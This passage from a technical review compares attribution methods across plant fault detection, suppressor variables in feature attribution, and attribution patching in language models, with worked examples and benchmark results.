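| ABIGX | 0.382 | 0.922 |
| Integrated gradients from a normal sample | 0.395 | 0.913 |
| Plain gradient | 0.470 | 0.897 |
| ABIGX, one variable at a time | 0.478 | 0.903 |

All five methods were worse than guessing at finding the root causes, yet all scored high on consistency. The nonlinear relative of RBC, in the last row, came closest to 0.5.

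The consistency test can favor smeared attributions. In the example with the plant below its average, switching only healthy sensor 2 from 0 to −3 raises the SPE to 7.3, while switching only faulty sensor 1 from 0 to 1 raises it to 0.3. A ranking that puts the healthy sensor first therefore scores better on the test. That ranking correctly describes how the model responds to these readings, but it does not locate the fault.

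The low correctness scores may not be entirely due to smearing. The root-cause labels come from descriptions of the faults, so the scores partly measure diagnosis. The controllers in this process spread disturbances, so a method could isolate the abnormal variables correctly and still get a low score. *ABIGX* also tested a classifier on images of silicon wafers, where the labelled pixels are the visible defect. Correctness was much higher there, at 0.814 for integrated gradients and 0.839 for ABIGX. This fits the explanation, though the model and the task also differed.

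A test with deliberate attacks provides clearer labels. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses the SWaT data set, which records 51 sensors and actuators in a small working water treatment plant and includes 41 attacks. To score a sensor, the method finds the three normal periods when the other sensors' readings were most like their current ones. It then substitutes the sensor's readings from those periods and records how much the anomaly score falls. This is a neural counterpart of the replacement that gave RBC minus 1 in the Gaussian case.

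With a variational autoencoder as the detector, the new method ranked 53.7% of the true root-cause sensors in its top three. For KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, the figure was 5.5%, about the same as random choice (3 in 51). Across five types of detector, the new method scored 42.5% to 56.4% and KernelSHAP scored 4.1% to 9.7%. However, ShaTS, another method based on Shapley values, scored 39.3% with the variational autoencoder, so KernelSHAP's poor result does not apply to Shapley values in general.

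Mishra and colleagues also prove that a sensor's scores under conditional and unconditional replacement differ by at most the detector's maximum sensitivity to that sensor, multiplied by the distance between the sensor's conditional and overall distributions. If the sensor is independent of the others, this distance is zero and the two scores are the same.

Shimillas, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection and Localization*, describe how an anomaly in one series spreads to a transformer's reconstruction of the others. This is smearing in a neural detector. To correct for it, they score each series by adding up the squared errors of all the series, weighting each error by how much the series being scored influences that reconstruction. On data from computer servers, when they selected as many top-ranked series as there were anomalous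 ones, they found 56% of the anomalous series. The best earlier method, which ranks series directly by reconstruction error, found 44%, and a method based on integrated gradients found 26%. Each method uses its own detector, so the differences are not due to the scoring alone.

The correction has no guarantee like RBC's. In a PCA model with one component, its score for each variable is proportional to that variable's loading, so in the three-sensor example it would rank sensor 1 first no matter which sensor had failed.

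On SWaT, Shimillas and colleagues found at most 4.2% of the anomalous series with any method. Mishra and colleagues counted the top three sensors and scored whole windows of time, so their results do not contradict this. The two studies' results are not comparable, since AERCA, which both groups tested, scored 29% in the Mishra evaluation and 1.3% in the Shimillas evaluation.

Other engineers reconstruct several inputs at once. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) uses ARCANA, which looks for a correction that lets an autoencoder reproduce the input well while changing few variables. It minimises

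(1 − α) · ½ · (SPE after the correction) + α · (sum of the absolute corrections),

with α = 0.8. If the autoencoder is linear and equivalent to PCA, this is the lasso applied to the SPE with equal penalties. In the earlier three-sensor example, where sensors 1 and 2 were faulty, that method never selected sensor 1 at any penalty strength. A nonlinear autoencoder might behave differently, but the formula itself does not rule out the same mistake.

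### Fault class smearing

A fault classifier identifies the type of fault, so it has to distinguish faults from one another as well as from normal operation. *ABIGX* argues that this creates a separate problem, which it calls fault class smearing.

The paper's example has N types of fault, each of which raises a different variable by the same amount f. All the variables also have independent random noise with standard deviation σ. In the best linear classifier, the score for a given fault has these weights:

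- N/(2N − 1) for the variable that the fault raises
- −1/(2N − 1) for each variable that another fault raises
- 0 for variables that no fault affects.

The negative weights help because a high reading in another fault's variable is evidence for that other fault. A plain gradient scores each variable by the absolute value of its weight, so the N − 1 non-faulty variables together receive (N − 1)/N of the faulty variable's score. With 14 faults this is 93%, but each non-faulty variable receives only a fourteenth of the faulty variable's score, so the ranking is still correct.

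Integrated gradients reduce smearing by multiplying each weight by the variable's distance from its normal average, which is usually small for a variable without a fault. The ratio becomes (N − 1)/N × 0.8σ/f. For 14 faults of five standard deviations each, it falls from 93% to about 15%.

*ABIGX* also gives a proof that its own baseline lowers the ratio further, but the proof assumes that the noise in the innocent variables is always positive, which lets it partly cancel the effect of the fault. If the noise can have either sign, as in the example itself, the same calculation gives a ratio no lower than that of ordinary integrated gradients.

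Despite the name, this is only analogous to smearing in contribution plots. In the linear classifier, changing the faulty reading does not alter an innocent variable's score for a given fault type. The score is non-zero because the classifier uses that variable. Whether a non-zero score is an error depends on what "innocent" means. The same is true for suppressor variables, which help a model by cancelling noise in other inputs.

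Studies of neural classifiers often compare attribution methods with one another. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) applied integrated gradients and SHAP to a network that classifies Tennessee Eastman faults. The two methods highlighted the same variables for most faults. When the reactor's cooling water temperature varied, both gave the highest scores to the reactor temperature, the temperature of the water leaving the reactor and the cooling water valve.

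SHAP and integrated gradients gave different results on four faults. For one of these, a random variation in the composition of a feed, SHAP highlighted the compressor's power use and the separator's cooling water temperature, while integrated gradients highlighted two variables in the reactor's cooling system. Gravanis and colleagues prefer the SHAP result, partly because its variables had moved further from normal. Using that criterion is close to ranking the variables by their scaled readings, which can miss a fault that breaks the relation between variables. Agreement between the methods is also weak evidence that either is correct, because on a quadratic index integrated gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline agree even when both rank a healthy sensor first.

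*An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach* (2026) uses four attribution methods for faults in automotive software. One is integrated gradients, for which the paper suggests a zero vector as a possible baseline. That baseline is the average of normal operation if the data are centred, but with raw readings it describes a machine whose sensors all read zero, which may be far from any normal state.

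### An index with a minimum

RBC requires an index with a lower bound. The SPE and T² have one because they are never negative. A classifier's logit, its raw score for a class before conversion to a probability, may have no lower bound. If the logit is w'x, moving input i by c in the right direction lowers it by |wᵢ|c. Since c can be arbitrarily large, every input with a non-zero weight has an infinite RBC.

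Converting the logits to probabilities bounds the fall. In a linear classifier, however, moving one input far enough drives the probability of the chosen class towards zero, unless every class gives that input the same weight. Each such input can therefore remove almost all of the probability, so the scores do not distinguish between them.

For classifiers, *ABIGX* uses a different index, the squared distance between a late layer's activations and their average for normal samples. The layer is usually the last one before the output. If it is a linear function of the inputs with weights W, and the inputs are centred on the normal average, the index is x'W'Wx. This is x'Mx with M = W'W, which is positive semidefinite, so the guarantee for a single faulty variable applies exactly. If the layer is nonlinear, the index is still never negative. As with kernel PCA, the earlier limit on an innocent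 variable's lead then applies if the software finds the true minimum.

The experimental results for this index are mixed. On the Tennessee Eastman classifier, *ABIGX* compared it with a version that found its baseline from the classifier's output probabilities. The new index scored higher on consistency (0.890 versus 0.726) but lower on correctness (0.557 versus 0.608).

The index also requires a set of normal samples, which a plant's records can provide. A network that labels photographs usually has no class of normal images, so anyone applying RBC to it would first have to choose a reference state and a way to measure distance from it.

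## Correlated inputs and suppressor variables in feature attribution

An effect similar to smearing occurs in neural network attributions when the inputs are correlated and the model relies on a suppressor variable, an input that has no association with the target but helps cancel noise in another input. Most attribution methods assign some importance to suppressors. This is not smearing in the strict sense, because a network that predicts a price or a diagnosis has no faulty sensor to find.

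*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) illustrates the problem using two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance. Because s and d are independent, x₂ by itself is useless for predicting s. But the model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly, which it could not do without x₂.

If s = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and gradient times input gives them scores of 4 and −3. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values give the same scores if the baseline is zero, because the model is linear. The scores add up to the prediction, which is 1. If the disturbance d is −3 instead, the prediction is still 1, but the scores become −2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. The input x₂, which is unrelated to the target, now has the largest score and the only positive one.

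Suppressors also occur in real data. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that is linked to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better if it subtracts the normal value for the patient's age from the measured one. Similarly, a model can use background pixels in a photograph to correct for the lighting.

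### How training spreads a signal across the weights

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) studies a slightly more general case, where XAI is short for explainable AI. The target is +1 or −1. The first input is the target plus noise, and the second, the suppressor, is only noise. The noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. In the best linear classifier, the suppressor's weight is −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative input. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 for the informative input and −0.71 for the suppressor.

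These weights follow a formula also used in plant monitoring. For two classes with the same Gaussian noise, the best linear classifier has weights w = M(μ₊ − μ₋), up to a constant, where M is the inverse covariance matrix of the noise and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average inputs of the two classes. Here the averages differ only in the first input, just as a faulty measurement may differ from normal in only one sensor. A monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance computes the same product, Mx, where x is the measurement's deviation from normal. The suppressor's weight therefore comes from the same off-diagonal entry of M that makes a fault smear onto another sensor.

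This is an identity between the weights and Mx, but the attribution scores are only analogous to smeared contributions. After training, the suppressor's gradient times input depends only on the suppressor's own value, so changing the informative input does not alter it. Training spreads the signal across the weights beforehand, whereas a plant monitor smears each new fault as it arrives.

### Two meanings of an innocent input

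The score of −3 for x₂ correctly reflects the model's use of x₂, but it is misleading if read as evidence that x₂ is associated with the target. Whether it counts as an error depends on whether an innocent input is defined as one that the model does not use or one that has no association with the target.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that attributions should describe the model. They distinguish a property of an object in the world from the number that enters the algorithm. Only these numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations in the world, so a feature's score should reflect what happens when someone changes its number and leaves the others alone.

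If the disturbance rises by 1, both inputs rise by 1 and the output does not change. If someone instead adds 1 to only the recorded value of x₂, the output falls by 1. The output is thus statistically independent of x₂ even though it is a function of x₂. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question whether it is clear what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

Others argue that attributions should mark only features associated with the target. Their criterion, the statistical association property, requires every input with a significantly non-zero score to have such an association. This is a necessary condition and does not determine how large the score should be. They justify it by how people use attributions. A doctor who sees a high score for something unrelated to the disease may reject a good model, and a scientist looking for risk factors may pursue a variable that is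 not a risk factor.

Haufe and colleagues also discuss a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from another input. An auditor who mistakes the second case for the first could end up increasing the attribute's influence, as the two-input example shows. Suppose s has a standard deviation of 1 and d a standard deviation of 3. The output x₁ − x₂ is uncorrelated with d. If the auditor objects to the weight on x₂ and the developers switch to x₁ alone, the correlation between the output and d rises to 0.95.

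Scores that describe the model are still useful for other purposes. If the sensor for x₂ starts to read 2 units too high, the prediction falls by 2. An engineer who saw a score of zero for x₂ would have no reason to maintain that sensor. Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different information and that no single explanation can provide all of it.

Their criterion also misses inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose two inputs are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and the target is their product. Neither input alone is associated with the target, so neither can receive credit under the criterion, although together they determine the target completely. Martin and Haufe (2026) acknowledge in *cc-Shapley* that, for this reason, looking at one feature at a time is not enough.

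### Tests with a known answer

For their two-class problem, Wilming and colleagues derived the scores of many methods exactly. With the variances and correlation given earlier, their formulas yield:

| Method | Informative input | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Pixel flipping: rise in squared error when the input's weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance: rise in squared error when the input's values are shuffled | 1.91 | 0.51 |

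SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations also assign importance to the suppressor. LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near one input, does too. A few methods give the suppressor exactly zero importance, and they all use the correlations in the training data as well as the model.

The result for pixel flipping matters because researchers often evaluate other methods by removing the inputs that a method ranks highest and checking whether the model's performance drops. Removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse, so a method that credits suppressors will pass this test. The consistency test for neural fault detectors had a similar weakness.

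*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested attribution methods on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal that distinguished the two classes occupied the upper and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class occupied the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right pixels were therefore suppressors, because they contained the disturbance but not the signal. The researchers generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate.

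Each method was scored by how often it ranked a pixel with signal above a pixel without it, so guessing would score 0.5. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6 even when the classifier was nearly perfect. A version of SHAP that allows for correlations between the inputs did moderately well, and the pattern methods, explained below, came close to 1. Permutation importance and one other method gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which contained only signal, than to the upper right corner, which contained no signal. The benchmark suits the pattern methods particularly well because its images are generated from the linear model those methods assume.

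Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to nonlinear problems. Their images have 64 by 64 pixels and contain shapes of four blocks, like the pieces in Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four classification problems:

- In the linear problem, a T in the upper left indicates one class and an L in the lower right indicates the other.
- The multiplicative problem uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape scales the background instead of being added to it.
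- In the rigid problem, the T or L appears at a random position and rotation.
- In the XOR problem, both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, so a background pixel near a shape can help a network subtract the noise from the shape. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination of problem and background and trained up to three types of model on each, with average accuracies between 85.8% and 100%. They then compared 16 attribution methods with four baselines that ignore the model, including two simple edge detectors.

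No method was best in every case, and most did worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. In the rigid and XOR problems with smoothed noise, an edge detector with no access to the network outperformed nearly all the attribution methods, partly because the shapes' sharp edges are easy to find on a smooth background.

The drop with smoothed noise doesn't by itself show suppression, because the signal strength often changed too. In the rigid problem, for example, the shape had a weight of 0.575 with independent noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues later controlled for this on small XOR images by keeping the signal strength constant while gradually replacing independent noise with smoothed noise. Every method they compared except their own got worse as the correlation increased.

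Some false positives in images have a cause other than suppression. A 2026 experiment that Haufe and colleagues summarise found that attribution methods favour visually prominent features, whether or not these are related to the target. This happened even with features that were absent during training, which a model cannot have learned to use as suppressors.

### The pattern transformation

The pattern method, which Haufe and other researchers proposed in 2014, converts the weights w of a linear model into

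a = Cov(x)w.

Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and each entry of a is the covariance between one input and the model's output. In the two-input example, with standard deviations of 1 for s and 3 for d, the variances of x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 9 and their covariance is 9. The weights are 1 and −1, so

a₁ = 10 − 9 = 1 and a₂ = 9 − 9 = 0.

Least squares, the usual way to fit a linear model, gives the weights w = Cov(x)⁻¹Cov(x, y), where y is the target. Multiplying w by Cov(x) cancels the inverse and leaves Cov(x, y), the covariance of each input with the target. The suppressor gets an attribution of zero because its covariance with the target is zero. For the two-class problem, Cov(x, y) is proportional to the difference between the class averages.

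Applying the same step to a plant monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance would turn Mx back into x, the deviation of each sensor from its own average. The pattern method therefore corresponds to the advice of Van den Kerkhof and colleagues to isolate faults by looking at each variable alone. Like that approach, it misses information that lies only in the relation between inputs.

The suppressor's score is zero only if the model removes the disturbance completely. Training often penalises large weights, which might lead the model to compute x₁ − ½x₂ instead. The pattern is then 5.5 for x₁ and 4.5 for x₂, so the suppressor scores nearly as high as the informative input. These scores correctly describe the output, which still contains half of the disturbance. But x₂ has no association with the target, so the method fails the criterion of Haufe and colleagues in this case.

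### PatternLocal

A nonlinear model has no single set of weights to transform. PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and colleagues, applies the transformation separately around each input that it explains:

1. Simplify the input if necessary, for instance by grouping pixels into larger patches.
2. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around this input, as LIME does. Call its weights w.
3. Apply this linear model to the training examples. Give each example a weight that decreases with its distance from the input being explained.
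4. For each feature, divide its weighted covariance with the linear model's output by the weighted variance of that output plus a constant λ, which keeps the estimate stable when there are few examples nearby.

The last step computes the scores using the linear model's output rather than the true labels, because the aim is still to explain the network.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate PatternLocal with a version of the XOR problem. The inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on the sign of s₁s₂. A model can recover this product as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The gradient of the product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), so the suppressor x₃ has a non-zero weight unless s₁ = s₂. The covariance of x₃ with the local linear model's output is Var(d)(w₁ − w₂ + w₃). Using the gradient as the weights makes the sum in parentheses s₂ − s₁ + s₁ − s₂ = 0. PatternLocal therefore gives x₃ a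 score of zero and gives x₁ and x₂ scores proportional to s₂ and s₁.

This derivation uses the covariance of the whole data set, although step 3 gives more weight to nearby examples. The difference can be large. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d are Gaussian with variance 1, the point to explain has s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, and the weights in step 3 follow a Gaussian curve with standard deviation τ. The size of the suppressor's score, relative to that of x₁ or x₂, is then 2/(1 + τ²):

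| Width of the neighbourhood, τ | Suppressor's relative score |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 |
| Very large | 0 |

In a very small neighbourhood, the correlation between the inputs almost disappears, so PatternLocal returns the gradient, which still includes the suppressor. A large neighbourhood removes the suppressor but may include regions where the network behaves differently, so users have to choose a size that balances the two problems.

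Gjølbye and colleagues chose the width and the other settings by trying 200 combinations and keeping the one whose scores best matched the known answer on validation images. They tuned LIME in the same way, but several other methods in the comparison had no settings to tune. In practice the answer is unknown, so users may not find settings that work as well. With this tuning, PatternLocal clearly outperformed all the other methods on the XOR and rigid problems of XAI-TRIS, except on the rigid problem with smoothed noise, where the edge detectors matched or beat it.

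The results were less favourable on brain scans with artificial lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the credit lay from the lesions (lower is better) and what percentage of it fell outside them. They did this once for all the scores and once for only those above 0.9 on a scale where the maximum is 1:

| | Distance, all scores | Outside lesions, all scores | Distance, high scores | Outside lesions, high scores |
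|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% | 0.102 | 82.7% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% | 0.196 | 97.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% | 0.166 | 53.8% |

When all scores were included, PatternLocal beat only one of its eight competitors, LIME. With only the high scores, it had the smallest distance, but integrated gradients still placed much less credit outside the lesions on average, with very large differences between images. Gjølbye and colleagues consider using only the high scores more realistic because people look mainly at the most prominent regions. PatternLocal also needs each feature to mean the same thing in every training example, which is reasonable for aligned brain scans but not for everyday photographs.

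### Filling in missing inputs

Conditional Shapley values fill in missing inputs with values that are likely given the inputs that are present, while interventional Shapley values draw them from their overall distribution. The original SHAP paper proposed the conditional version but used the interventional one as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the correct method, and that attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distribution more accurately are mistaken.

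Conditional values credited unused inputs in the diabetes model of Sundararajan and Najmi, and the main example from Janzing and colleagues shows why. A model returns its first input and ignores the second. The two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average. Interventional values give all of this ½ to the first input, while conditional values give ¼ to each, because anyone who knows the second input can infer the first.

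Conditional values do not remove suppressors from the attribution either. In the example with s = 1 and d = 3, suppose s and d are Gaussian with the standard deviations used above. If only x₁ = 4 is known, the expected output is 0.4, because most of the variation in x₁ comes from the disturbance. If only x₂ is known, the expected output is 0, and if both are known, it is 1. Averaging over the two orders of learning the inputs gives 0.7 to x₁ and 0.3 to x₂. If the disturbance is −3 instead, x₁ gets 0.4 and x₂ gets 0.6, so the suppressor x₂ ranks first.

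Martin and Haufe trace the suppressor's share to a causal effect called collider bias. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and a large breakfast raise blood glucose:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + noise.

Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. But once the glucose level is known, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it could also explain a high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

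Their remedy, cc-Shapley, treats the other inputs as if someone had set them by intervention. If an experimenter fixes the glucose level, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast size provides no information about the disease and its score is zero. Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley gives zero to any input with no open causal path to the target, meaning no path along which an association can arise. They also tested the method on protein measurements from cells. Two of the proteins each had a positive association with the target on their own. Ordinary Shapley values departed from that association, and cc-Shapley values agreed with it better.

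cc-Shapley needs a correct diagram of what causes what, with no hidden common causes. For each input, it also has to fit two models for every subset of the other inputs, which is impractical for more than a few inputs. It is also hard to apply to pixels, because the same pixel can show different things in different images. Since it predicts the target directly, its scores describe the world rather than any particular trained network.

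### Credit for an input the model ignores

Methods that avoid crediting suppressors can instead credit inputs that the model ignores. Add a third input to the example, x₃ = s + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The model x₁ − x₂ already recovers s exactly, so x₃ has a weight of zero, but such a method can still credit x₃ because it is related to the target. Whether x₂ or x₃ counts as innocent depends on whether "innocent" means unrelated to the target, as x₂ is, or ignored by the model, as x₃ is.

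The covariance between x₃ and the output is the variance of s, which is 1. The pattern method therefore gives x₃ exactly the same credit as x₁. Adding more noise to x₃ makes it a worse predictor but does not change this covariance. These are the scores when s = 1, d = 3 and the noise in x₃ happens to be zero:

| | x₁ | x₂ (suppressor) | x₃ (ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | 4 | 3 | 1 |
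| Gradient times input, or interventional Shapley value | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| cc-Shapley value, if x₂ is a direct cause of x₁ | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Weight times pattern | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient times input correctly identifies the inputs the model uses, and the pattern and cc-Shapley correctly identify those associated with the target. Conditional Shapley values are wrong by both criteria because they credit the ignored input, which the model doesn't use, and the suppressor, which isn't associated with the target. They did suit Takeishi's different task of finding an altered variable.

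The last row multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern. Wilming and colleagues describe this as the form PatternAttribution takes for linear models. The product is nonzero only for inputs that the model uses and that also covary with its output, so only x₁ gets credit. This narrower criterion still doesn't show that the prediction would fail without x₂. On XAI-TRIS, PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem but not on most of the nonlinear ones.

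### Requirements that conflict

Haufe and colleagues cite *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) among the theoretical studies that exposed systematic failures of attribution methods. The two-input example is enough to prove some simple limits of this kind.

Sundararajan and colleagues require a property called sensitivity. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the model's output differs too, that feature must get a non-zero score. For the model x₁ − x₂, the input (0, 3) differs from the baseline (0, 0) only in x₂, and the output changes from 0 to −3, so sensitivity requires a non-zero score for x₂. The statistical association property requires a score of zero, so no method can satisfy both, however much data or computing power it uses.

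A second limit applies to methods that examine only the model. Suppose another model computes x₁ − x₂, but x₁ is a household's income, x₂ is its spending and the target is its savings. Both inputs are associated with the target. A method that uses only the function, the input and a baseline must give the same scores here as in the suppressor example if the input and baseline values are the same. It will therefore either credit a suppressor or withhold credit from an informative input. To avoid this, a method needs information about the data, which the pattern method gets from the covariance matrix.

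Completeness, the rule that scores add up to the change in output, also limits what a score can show. With a single input, the score must equal F(x) − F(b), whatever the function does between the baseline b and the input x. The functions x and 4x − 3x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both get a score of 1. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the first function and lowers the second. A user who wants to know the effect of a small increase would do better to change the input slightly and run the model again.

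## Estimating the effect of internal components by patching

Activation patching takes a lot of computation because every component needs its own run of the network. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effect of patching every component from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation.

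### One gradient for all the components

In the earlier example, a network runs on "The capital of Italy is" with one activation copied from "The capital of France is". Attribution patching estimates the effect in four steps:

1. Choose two matched inputs and a number that summarises the output, called the metric. Here it could be the network's raw score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome".
2. Run the network on both inputs and store every activation. For one component, call the Italian activation a, the French one a', and the difference δ = a' − a.
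3. Calculate the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation in the Italian run. A single backward pass through the network gives all these gradients.
4. For each component, multiply δ by the gradient, entry by entry, and add up the products.

Let F(a) be the metric as a function of this one activation, with everything after it recomputed. Then

exact effect = F(a + δ) − F(a), and estimated effect = δ · (gradient of F at a).

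If an activation is 2 in the Italian run and 5 in the French one, and the metric rises by 0.4 per unit of activation, the estimate is (5 − 2) × 0.4 = 1.2. This is gradient times input with the French activation as the baseline, except that the sign is reversed.

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to choose which components to patch exactly. They patch the ones with the highest scores, which reveals any of those scores that are too high. Components whose scores are wrongly low don't get this check, so the paper focuses on errors of that kind.

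The same idea works for connections. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. Every component therefore has a connection, or edge, to every later one. Even GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which scores each edge by multiplying the difference in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. The edges with the largest absolute scores form the proposed circuit.

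Syed and colleagues compared these circuits with ones other researchers had worked out by hand. On two of three tasks, their method recovered the known circuits better than ACDC, a slower search based on exact patching. But its scores were poor estimates of the exact effects, which explained only 27% of the variation in the scores on the one task where they checked (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

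A least-squares line also flattens when two sets of scores agree poorly, whatever their sizes. The correlation here is about 0.52, the square root of 0.27. A slope this close to the correlation means the two sets have almost the same spread, so the slope mostly reflects scatter rather than a uniform doubling. Syed and colleagues did find overestimation for the edges with unusually high estimates. As they moved the activation gradually from one value to the other, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

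Agreement also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares exact and estimated effects in two models that control robots. In one, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089 and not statistically significant. When the researchers changed a direction in the instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change they tried, but exact patching measured a negative effect.

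### When the estimate is exactly double

On a fault detection index, the error of the first-order estimate has a simple formula. If variable i changes by δ, the index x'Mx changes by

2δ(Mx)ᵢ + mᵢᵢδ².

The gradient supplies only the first term. To reconstruct the variable, the software uses δ = −(Mx)ᵢ/mᵢᵢ. The first term is then −2(Mx)ᵢ²/mᵢᵢ and the second is +(Mx)ᵢ²/mᵢᵢ. The first-order estimate of the fall is therefore exactly twice the RBC, and the second-order term corrects it exactly. In the three-sensor example with the measurement (7, 0, 0), this gives:

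| | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 (innocent) | Sensor 3 (innocent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate of the fall in SPE | 26 | 16.2 | 6.4 |
| Second-order correction | −13 | −8.1 | −3.2 |
| Exact fall (RBC) | 13 | 8.1 | 3.2 |

The SPE cannot fall by the estimated 26, because it is 13 to begin with and cannot go below zero. The estimate is too large because it uses the initial slope throughout, while the SPE actually levels off as it approaches its minimum.

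With the best replacement value, the estimated fall is twice the exact one for every sensor, so the ranking is unchanged. Other replacement values can change the ranking. Suppose the measurement is (1, −3, −2), as in the plant running below average, and the software replaces each reading with zero. The estimated falls are 3.7, 15.4 and 6.9, while the exact ones are 3.4, 8.1 and 3.2. The estimate ranks sensor 3 above sensor 1, which reverses their exact order.

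The estimate also depends on whether the gradient is computed at the faulty reading or the reconstructed one. The reconstructed reading minimizes the index, so the gradient there is zero. The estimated effect of restoring the faulty reading is therefore also zero, although the true effect is the whole RBC.

Neural networks have the same problem with some metrics, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the unedited run. Before any edit, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so all the gradients are zero and every component gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used other metrics.

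A gradient can also be nearly zero because a component has saturated. An attention head distributes weights between 0 and 1 over the positions in a text. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change in the head's inputs hardly affects it, but a large change may alter it a lot. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the inputs to attention takes less computation than two extra runs. They found that this change greatly reduced the number of important components the method missed.

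### Averaging gradients between the two inputs

On the quadratic index, the slope at one end gives twice the RBC and the slope at the other end gives zero. Their average and the slope at the midpoint both give the RBC exactly. For other smooth functions, both methods are approximate, and when the change is small, the error from averaging the two ends is about −2 times the midpoint error. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) derives the same ratio for attribution patching on mirrored sets of inputs and finds that midpoint gradients come close to the exact effect.

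*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applies integrated gradients to edges in a method called EAP-IG. The method blends the two inputs in several proportions, averages the gradients over the blends, and multiplies the average by the difference in activation as before. Five blends are enough in practice. The averaged gradient is usually not zero even for the KL divergence, so EAP-IG can use that metric.

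The error depends on which blends are used. EAP-IG takes its gradients at the end of each fifth of the path, which on the quadratic index would overestimate the RBC by 20%. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes them at the middle of each interval, which requires no more gradients and would give the exact RBC. With T intervals, using midpoints makes the error shrink roughly as 1/T² instead of 1/T.

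Blending whole inputs also changes all the components together, which can make EAP-IG less accurate than the simpler method for estimating the effect of patching one component. In the earlier example of a product of 2 and 3, removing either input lowers the output by 6. The ordinary gradient attributes 6 to each input, but averaging along the joint path attributes only 3 to each.

This may help explain a mixed result from Hanna and colleagues. On six tasks with GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG scores correlated with exact effects at above 0.8, higher than the simpler method's scores on every task. But its total error was not consistently lower, and the simpler method ranked the full list of edges more accurately. EAP-IG was better mainly at identifying the 50 or so most important edges.

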